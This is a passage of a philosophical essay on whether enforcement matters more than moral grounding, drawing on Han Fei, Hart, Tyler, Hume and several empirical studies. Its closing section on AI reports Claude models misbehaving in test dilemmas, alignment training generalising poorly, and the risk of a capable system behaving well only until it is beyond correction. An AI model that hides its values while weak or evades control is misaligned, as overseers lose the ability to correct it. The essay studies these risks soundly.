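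One reply is that soldiers can fear one another. Each fights because he expects the others to shoot him if he runs, and they would shoot him because they expect to be shot if they refuse. An army like this could function for some time without any loyalty. But it depends on each soldier expecting the others to shoot, and a rumour of mutiny might be enough to change that expectation.

Han Fei thought honest enforcers were scarce, with hardly ten men of real integrity to fill hundreds of offices, so he wanted the ruler to control officials with rewards and punishments instead of waiting for good men. The ruler would then need to know what hundreds of officials were doing, and he would learn most of it from other officials. Han Fei also wavered about how much a ruler needs the people's goodwill. The sinologist Yuri Pines points out that in one chapter Han Fei ridicules the advice to win the people's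 hearts, while in another he treats winning them as essential.

Enforcers also need a standard for choosing whom to punish. Han Fei tells of a man in the state of Chu, called Honest Gong, who reported his father for stealing a sheep. The magistrate decided that Gong had been honest towards his ruler but a villain to his father, and had him executed. After that, Han Fei says, nobody in Chu reported serious crimes. The magistrate already had enough force, and more would not have settled his disagreement with Han Fei over whether a son's duty to his father came before his duty to the state.

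So enforcement can't replace moral motives everywhere in a society, and the fifth step is false if it means that it can. But enforcers don't need a *true* account of what grounds their rules. Craig's soldiers will fight as hard for a sovereign they wrongly believe God appointed as for one who deserves their loyalty. Enforcers' beliefs about grounding can affect how well they enforce a rule, and therefore how a defier behaves, even if he shares none of those beliefs.

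### The puzzled man and the bad man

H.L.A. Hart thought that theories based on sanctions ignored most of the people who live under law. *How to Explain Things with Force* (2016), a review of Schauer's book, describes Hart's "puzzled man", who wants to know what the law is so that he knows what to do. Hart contrasted him with the "bad man" of the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wants to know only what will happen to him if he breaks the law. Hart held that a legal system can exist if its officials accept its rules, but he assumed that in a healthy system most citizens would accept them too.

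Their acceptance makes it easier to punish everyone else. Suppose the police in a town can solve 20 thefts a month, and the penalty for theft is 500. If only 20 people steal, the police can catch them all, and each can expect a penalty of 500. If 400 people steal, each has a one in twenty chance of being caught, so the expected penalty falls to 25. A theft that gains 100 is then worth the risk, though it would not be if only 20 people stole.

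In *Understanding the Force of Law*, a critical review of Schauer's book, the American psychologist Tyler (2016) argues that acceptance explains obedience to the law better than fear does. In the 1980s he interviewed a random sample of people in Chicago about drunk driving, speeding, shoplifting, illegal parking and littering. He estimated how strongly each of four beliefs predicted whether they said they obeyed the law, holding the other three constant. A national survey in 2012 gave similar results. The figures are standardised, so 0 means no relationship.

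| | Chicago, 1980s | United States, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| The act is morally wrong | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| I ought to obey the law | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Other people would disapprove | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| I would probably be caught and punished | 0.02 | 0.00 |

The figures in the last two rows were not statistically significant, but that doesn't show that Chicago could have done without its police. Everyone in the sample lived under much the same system of enforcement, and the study measured only whether people who thought the risk was higher were more law-abiding. The respondents were also ordinary residents describing their own minor offences. A survey like this includes few determined defiers, and an opportunist might lie to the interviewer.

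Schauer objects that people who think shoplifting is wrong might avoid it even if it were legal, so their honesty doesn't show that they obey the law because it is the law. Tyler tried to answer this by separating acts that nearly everyone condemned from acts that fewer people did. Perceived risk mattered more for the second group, with a correlation of 0.16 in magnitude compared with 0.07 for the first, while belief in the law's legitimacy mattered about equally for both. Tyler admits that the test is rough. He put littering, which 91% of people thought wrong, in the second group and buying stolen goods, which 92% thought wrong, in the first.

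Tyler is more convincing when he complains that Schauer doesn't count a sense of obligation as a reason for obeying the law because it is the law. Someone who obeys because he thinks he ought to obey the law seems to be exactly the puzzled man Hart had in mind. Others doubt Hart too, though Schauer has gone further than most by asking *Was Austin Right after All?* On the other side, the economist Rasmusen (2015), in *Law, Coercion, and Expression*, questions whether penalties are even the typical reason people comply.

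People will also follow a rule that has little to back it. *Norms as obligations* (Hoeft, Kurschilgen and Mill, 2025; this Mill is an economist at Mannheim) reports an online experiment in which participants made choices that affected another person's earnings, and could first find out how. The experimenters also gave some participants a rule about what to choose. Most followed it, whether it required them to benefit themselves or to make a sacrifice, and they took less interest in how their choice would affect the other person. Hoeft and colleagues see this as support for Hart's side of the debate. It also gives some support to Han Fei, who thought people submit to position more readily than to righteousness.

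When people see an authority as legitimate, it may need less punishment to secure obedience to its rules, but people can obey its appalling orders just as readily. Tyler mentions a study of the My Lai massacre, in which American soldiers killed Vietnamese civilians. In a national sample of Americans, 51% said they would shoot civilians in that situation if ordered to.

Hart and Tyler are probably right about most people, but the numbered argument is about people who don't accept the rule. The puzzled man isn't one of them, but the bad man is, and he still needs a reason to expect a penalty.

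### A fine for late parents

Penalties can also weaken the motives that were keeping people honest. In the *Analects* (2.3), Confucius says that people governed by regulations and punishments will try to avoid punishment but have no sense of shame. If a ruler leads them by virtue and ritual instead, they will feel shame and correct themselves. Han Fei answers with the example of the young man whom neither love nor teaching could improve.

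The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported a small test of this in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000). They studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, where a teacher had to stay behind when parents collected their children late. After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a fine of ten shekels, about three dollars, for parents who were more than ten minutes late. Lateness at those centres roughly doubled. The centres dropped the fine after twelve weeks, but parents kept arriving late.

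The usual explanation is that the fine turned an imposition on the teacher into a service parents could buy. Suppose a father values another half hour at work at 20, but would pay 25 to avoid feeling guilty about the teacher. He leaves on time. If a fine of 10 removes his guilt, he stays at work, because the half hour is worth more to him than the fine. If the centre then abolishes the fine and his guilt doesn't return, he faces neither a fine nor guilt for being late.

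Gneezy and Rustichini also suggested another explanation, one that doesn't involve guilt. Parents may not have known what the centre would do if they were often late. Once it introduced the fine, they learned that the worst they could expect was a bill for ten shekels. If so, enforcement failed because it was too mild, and most parents would presumably have come on time if the fine had been 100 shekels.

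Either way, the study doesn't refute the claim that a large enough penalty deters people. But if the fine did remove the parents' guilt, then enforcement and motives, which the fifth step lists as alternatives, can interfere with each other. This would mainly affect people who already had a conscience. An amoralist has no guilt for a fine to replace, so he could become less punctual only if he learned from the fine that he had nothing worse to fear. But the day-care centre has to set one fine for everybody.

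Punishment doesn't always have this effect. Hoeft and colleagues cite one experiment in which official sanctions displaced people's own efforts to enforce a norm, and another in which presenting a rule as law made such efforts more effective. They also suggest that a fine should produce more compliance than a tax of the same size because it marks the act as a breach of duty, but the parents in Haifa seem to have treated the fine as a tax.

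### A judge nobody escapes

The last objection is that God does enforce morality, and that nobody else can enforce it completely. On 24 February 2009, at Columbia University, the American philosophers William Lane Craig and Shelly Kagan debated whether God is necessary for morality. Rice (2009) described the event for a Christian student organisation in *Life's Hardest Questions*. According to the summary in *Is God necessary for morality?* (2012), Craig argued that God grounds moral values, duties and accountability, by which he meant that our ultimate fate depends on how we act.

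Kagan defended a social contract theory, which Moral Apologetics' *Debate* summarises as basing objective and binding obligations on an implicit agreement between members of a society. He denied that our actions need eternal consequences in order to matter. This is a good answer about validity, because torture is terrible for the victim while it lasts and doesn't become acceptable if the torturer dies unpunished and is never judged. Craig later wrote, in *Contemporary moral arguments*, that he hadn't pressed his objections to Kagan's theory because the organisers wanted a friendly dialogue.

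But Kagan's answer doesn't include an enforcer. An amoralist can agree that rational people would accept a rule against theft and still keep the wallet. Williams thought that even agreements people make out of a common fear of disaster are bound to be unstable without some external sanction. If Craig is right about God, however, the second premise is misleading, because the being who grounds the rule also eventually punishes every breach.

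Even then, God answers the defier by punishing him, not by grounding the rule. A god could punish people for breaking human rules, or could issue valid commands and leave us to enforce them. Williams, who was an atheist, saw nothing wrong with the general shape of the crude religious view that God backs morality with rewards and punishments. If it were true, it would explain why everyone has a good reason to respect other people's interests. He just thought that anyone who understands the world at all knows it isn't run like that.

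A final judgment also affects how people act now only if they expect it. Atheists don't, and believers often discount it or count on mercy. Craig's claim may comfort a victim whose attacker was never caught, because it means justice can still come after death, but it can protect her only if the attacker believes it beforehand.

### Which defiers does the argument cover?

The argument is strongest for the amoralist and the opportunist. A better explanation of why keeping the wallet is wrong gives the amoralist nothing he cares about. The opportunist may accept any theory of morality that makes him look respectable. A new belief about God would change what the opportunist does if it convinced him that somebody was always watching, but he would then be acting on the penalty he expected.

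A locked till may be enough to stop a weak-willed person from stealing, but the case that enforcement matters more than grounding is much weaker for the sceptic and the rebel. Some sceptics would keep a moral rule if they thought it was valid, so an argument about grounding could be enough for them without any threat. A rebel might comply willingly if he came to think that God deserved obedience, or that the rule came from his equals rather than a tyrant.

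A change in what grounds a rule therefore alters someone's conduct only if it changes what he or the people around him want or expect. With an amoralist or an opportunist, the change usually has to work through the people around him. Someone trying to protect wallets from either of them should worry more about catching them than about converting them. She will still need people who care enough about theft to report it, and a reason to think the rule they enforce is a good one.

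## How much good conduct do values secure without enforcement?

It is hard to tell how much moral concern about theft achieves without a penalty, partly because people confuse three things: believing a theory of what grounds morality, such as that God commands it; being able to say which acts are wrong; and having internalised a norm. A theologian may have a detailed theory of obligation and know that he ought to return a wallet, yet keep it because he has not internalised the norm. A child who has internalised it may run down the street after the owner without ever having wondered where morality comes from.

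### A question outside the subway

Young and Durwin (2012), in *Moral realism as moral motivation*, tested whether a theory of morality affects conduct. Durwin, working as a canvasser near subway stations in greater Boston, asked 138 passers-by to give money to a charity for poor children. Before describing the charity, he asked some of them whether they agreed that "some things are just morally right or wrong", wherever a person comes from. This is roughly moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts. He asked others an antirealist question, whether our morals come from our culture and upbringing, so that moral questions have no absolutely right answers, and he asked a control group neither question. People asked the realist question were twice as likely to donate as people in either other group.

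This is only a rough test of beliefs about grounding, because a divine command theorist and an atheist who thinks moral facts resemble mathematical ones could both agree with the realist question. The questions presumably changed what the passers-by had in mind when Durwin asked for money. They probably didn't change anyone's theory, since all but one of the passers-by agreed with whichever question they heard.

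People who had heard the antirealist question gave about as often as the control group. The experiment therefore doesn't support the worry that people behave worse once they hear that morality is a human product, though with about 45 people per group it could have missed a modest effect.

In a second experiment, conducted online, 191 people said how much of $20 they would hypothetically give to a charity of their choice. The average was $9.86 after the realist question, $7.32 after an antirealist one and $6.17 after a question about online research. Only 80% of the realist group would have given anything, compared with 90% of each of the other groups, though this difference may be due to chance. Unlike in the Boston experiment, the realist question did not produce more donors.

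*Empirical research on folk moral objectivism* reports that people prompted to think of morality as objective were less likely to cheat in a lottery, and less likely to say they would steal, than people prompted to think of it as subjective (Rai and Holyoak 2013, *Exposure to Moral Relativism Compromises Moral Behavior*).

Zhang, Tong and Peng (2024), in *Moral Believer or Moral Problem-Solver?*, adapted the question about stealing for 150 people in China. Each read a short text about marriage customs, then imagined an automated checkout charging far too little for a product. They rated how likely they were to buy it, from 1 (absolutely not) to 7 (definitely). The average was 3.38 for those whose text presented morality as a product of culture, 2.54 for those whose text presented it as absolute, and 2.48 for those whose text presented moral rules as tools that societies develop to solve their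 problems.

The third group read that morality is a tool people developed, which makes it as much a human product as a custom is, yet they were no more willing to take advantage of the mistake than those who had read that morality is absolute. Perhaps the relativist text loosened people's scruples mainly by suggesting that one set of rules is as good as another, not by suggesting that people make the rules. But everyone in the study read one of the three texts, so it can't show whether relativism made people less honest or the other two texts made them more so.

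All of these effects need more testing. FORRT's *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*, a page in an online atlas of replications, lists neither of the original studies. It covers only 58 of the journal's papers, so the two studies may have been replicated elsewhere. Of the 38 listed papers with a replication, 21 failed to replicate at least once, although researchers may prefer to repeat findings they already doubt.

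Even if the effect is real, it may depend on fear of punishment. Young and Durwin suggest that breaking a rule may seem to have worse consequences when people think of the rule as real, because they become more sensitive to punishment by God, by other people or by themselves. Sarkissian and Phelan found some support for this in *Moral Objectivism and a Punishing God*. Religious believers became more likely to describe God as punishing when they were prompted to think of morality as objective. A realist question might then raise a person's estimate of C or P in Bentham's condition, and the extra donations would not be evidence that grounding motivates people by itself.

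### Professors of ethics

A question from a stranger is a weak way to change how somebody thinks about morality, but ethics professors have thought about it for years, and many have read most of the theories. *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014) compared 198 of them with 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments, using a survey on eight matters, including voting, keeping in touch with one's mother, eating meat, giving blood and answering students' emails.

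The ethicists held somewhat stricter views about eating meat and giving to charity. But an earlier version, *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2011), reports that they did not behave significantly better than both comparison groups on any of the eight issues. It also mentions the authors' previous studies, in which ethicists voted no more often than other professors and ethics books went missing from academic libraries more often than other philosophy books. (Environmental ethicists did leave less rubbish behind in their conference rooms.)

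People may lie about their good deeds, so the researchers compared some of the professors' answers with their behavior. They had sent the professors emails that appeared to come from students. BioEdge reports that ethicists replied to 62% of the emails and non-philosophers to 58%, which is not a significant difference. Professors who claimed to reply to at least 98% of students' emails had replied to 64.3% of the ones the researchers sent.

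Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the study with 417 professors in German-speaking countries, as Open Culture's *Do Ethicists Behave Better Than the Rest of Us?* (2019) describes. Ethicists again behaved no better on most issues. But they held stricter views about eating meat and reported eating less of it, so moral argument may sometimes change what people eat.

The studies are weak evidence on whether one theory of grounding works better than another, since ethicists disagree about what grounds morality. They also can't rule out that ethicists start out behaving worse than their colleagues and improve, though this seems unlikely. And they compare only employed professors, most of whom presumably return wallets they find. Still, if studying moral theories for a whole career makes so little difference to how professors behave, learning the correct theory probably wouldn't change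 a thief's behavior much.

### Knowing what is wrong

Psychologists often test moral knowledge by asking people to distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of convention. Hitting another child would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, whereas talking in class is wrong only because a rule forbids it. In a 1995 study, James Blair found that psychopathic offenders drew this distinction badly, treating breaches of convention as seriously as moral wrongs. But a prisoner might do that simply to impress whoever was assessing him.

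In *Can Psychopathic Offenders Discern Moral Wrongs?*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) asked 109 prisoners, who varied in how psychopathic they were, to sort a list of acts by whether they were morally wrong. The prisoners were told in advance that half the acts were, so condemning every act would do no better than guessing. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the prisoners sorted the acts, although some components of psychopathy did, and so did IQ. Aharoni and colleagues concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to say that psychopathic people cannot know what is morally wrong.

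A motivational internalist could reply that these prisoners, like Hare's criminal, knew only what other people call wrong. The sorting task can't settle whether that is true, but it suggests that someone can be good at recognising moral wrongs and still have the callousness and criminal record that earn a high psychopathy score. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that moral judgments typically motivate people at least somewhat. If so, the amoralist is unusual, but teaching him which acts are wrong could be a waste of time, because he may already know.

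### Parking in New York

The best evidence about internalised norms would come from people who could break a rule openly and repeatedly without a penalty. In *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement* (2007), the economists Raymond Fisman and Edward Miguel studied such a group, United Nations diplomats in New York, whose immunity meant that nobody could make them pay parking tickets. Between November 1997 and the end of 2002, the diplomats ran up more than 150,000 unpaid tickets, worth over $18 million.

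Kuwait's diplomats averaged nearly 250 unpaid tickets each per year and Egypt's about 140, while those from Norway, Sweden, Canada, Japan and Colombia had none. Diplomats generally had more if their country had a reputation for corruption or if the United States was unpopular there.

In late 2002 the city began taking the diplomatic plates off cars with more than three unpaid tickets. A new law also allowed the United States to deduct from a country's foreign aid 110% of what its diplomats owed. Unpaid tickets fell by about 98%.

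For five years diplomats parked on the same streets and none had to pay a fine, yet some missions had a perfect record and others parked wherever they liked. Hardly anybody thinks parking rules come from God, so a rule that rests entirely on human agreement can be secure among people who have taken it to heart. Among the missions that hadn't, a credible penalty reduced illegal parking within months, after years of unpaid tickets had failed to do so.

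The Norwegians may have had reasons besides their values to behave well. Fisman and Miguel counted unpaid tickets, so a mission that made its staff pay their fines would also have had a clean record. A diplomat might have worried about his foreign ministry or a newspaper at home. Enforcement may also explain where the norm came from. Someone who grew up where the police punished bad parking could have acquired a habit that lasted after he moved somewhere they couldn't punish him. Mill thought external sanctions train a conscience in this way. If so, the good conduct that values secured in New York was partly a result of earlier enforcement at home.

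Other evidence suggests that values have a modest effect. *Are Free Will Believers Nicer People?* reports four studies that measured people's beliefs about free will and their moral identity, which is how central being moral was to their idea of themselves. Believing in free will, a philosophical theory, did not make people nicer. People with a stronger moral identity were more generous in three of the four studies, and they cheated less in all three that measured cheating. But the correlation between moral identity and generosity was only 0.17, which accounts for about 3% of the variation between people.

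### Too strong to punish

New York's police couldn't fine the diplomats, but Congress could. Some agents might be so strong that nobody could penalise them at all.

Hobbes thought God was in this position. In chapter 31 of *Leviathan*, he says that God's right to rule people and punish them comes from his "irresistible power", not from any gratitude they owe him for creating them. When Job complains that he has suffered without sinning, God answers by asking where Job was when he laid the foundations of the earth. Hobbes takes this to mean that God's power justified Job's suffering.

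Hobbes applies the same reasoning to human beings. People need covenants and a sovereign because they are roughly equal, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or with help. Had there been a man whose power nobody could resist, Hobbes says, there would have been no reason for him not to rule the others "according to his own discretion". Hobbes's answer to the Foole relies on the need for confederates, so it gives such a man no reason to keep his word.

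In the *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, Hume imagines rational creatures living among us who are so much weaker in body and mind that they could never retaliate, whatever we did to them. He thinks "the laws of humanity" would bind us to treat them gently, but we would not, properly speaking, owe them justice, and they could own no property. They would have to give up whatever we wanted, and only our compassion and kindness would protect them.

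Hume's account of where justice comes from implies that the strong owe no justice to creatures too weak to resist them, since they would gain nothing by it. Many people will think he is wrong, because if a baby can be wronged, then being harmless doesn't take away anyone's rights. But this dispute is about authority, and even if Hume is mistaken and the weak creatures have a perfect right to their possessions, they still can't make anybody respect it.

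Hume's own examples show how unreliable compassion can be. He says that Europeans' superiority over the native peoples of America tempted them to think they were dealing with creatures too weak to resist, and that they threw off all restraints of justice "and even of humanity". He also mentions animals, which can hardly ever punish us. Many people who would never hurt a dog eat pigs kept in conditions they would rather not see. But a baby can't punish its parents either, and most parents get up at night to feed it, even though no neighbour would know if they made it wait.

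If an agent of this kind defies a rule, only a change of motive will alter his conduct, because P is zero for every possible enforcer. He will take anything worth having unless doing so would conflict with his own values, so other people can rely only on his motives.

Defenders of divine command theory already accept that God's good conduct does not depend on enforcement. The chain of enforcers ends with him and nobody can punish him, so if his commands are not cruel, the reason must be his character. Adams builds this into his theory by counting only a loving God's commands as moral obligations.

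Human rulers are rarely, if ever, this secure, because their guards can turn against them. So a believer in enforcement can reasonably answer that people should act early, by dividing power and stopping anyone from becoming too powerful to resist. This is good advice as long as it works. But an opportunist who expects to become strong has good reason to behave well until then, so others will learn little about his values by watching him while he is weak.

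### Artificial agents

Writers on artificial intelligence discuss this problem because they think some future systems may be more capable than the people trying to control them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, argued in *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008) that nobody should expect to reason such a system into being good. He treats a mind as a physical system, so for any argument that persuades one mind, there is a possible mind that takes in the same words and is not persuaded.

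This extends the point about the amoralist from unusual humans to all possible minds. It doesn't refute any moral theory, because an argument can be sound even if some possible mind would ignore it. It also doesn't show how common such minds would be among the systems people build. Developers can also shape what a system values before it is strong enough to refuse, an option Socrates didn't have with the owner of the ring.

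In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers whether even a superintelligent system would be beyond everyone's reach. He suggests that far more powerful beings may exist elsewhere, such as advanced civilisations, the makers of a simulation we live in, or a god. Their preferences or agreements might amount to norms for the whole cosmos. Bostrom thinks we may have moral and prudential reasons to create AI that respects those norms, and he recommends humility about insisting on our own.

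A system that took this seriously would be in roughly the position of Adeimantus's young man, who can't be certain that nobody is watching him. Even a small C might restrain it if the possible penalty were large. But it's doubtful that this would protect people, because the cosmic host might not care what happens to them, and the system would have to guess what the host wanted.

Researchers have begun to test how well training can give an AI system values that it still acts on in new situations. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues experimented on older versions of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. One of their tests put the model into fictional dilemmas where it could misbehave. Training it on cases much like those in the test raised its score there but did not improve its results on separate audits. Training it to advise people about *their* ethical dilemmas reduced its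 own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, although giving advice is a different task. Training it on documents about Anthropic's account of how Claude should act and why also helped.

Stories about AIs behaving well also helped, and a story is a kind of example, so the results don't clearly show that teaching reasons works better than teaching by example. They also don't show that a theory of what morality is based on had any effect. A model could learn to weigh other people's interests in many different situations without a view on whether God or human agreement makes those interests count.

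Other evidence from the same company is less encouraging. Writing for Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside its models, Jack Lindsey (December 2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. A person who was honest at work but stole from his friends would have a similar defect, and his colleagues probably wouldn't notice it.

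For now, developers can retrain a model or switch it off, so no AI system is in the position of Hume's human lords. In October 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Limited abilities are a reason to feel fairly safe around a model, but that reason will weaken as models become more capable.
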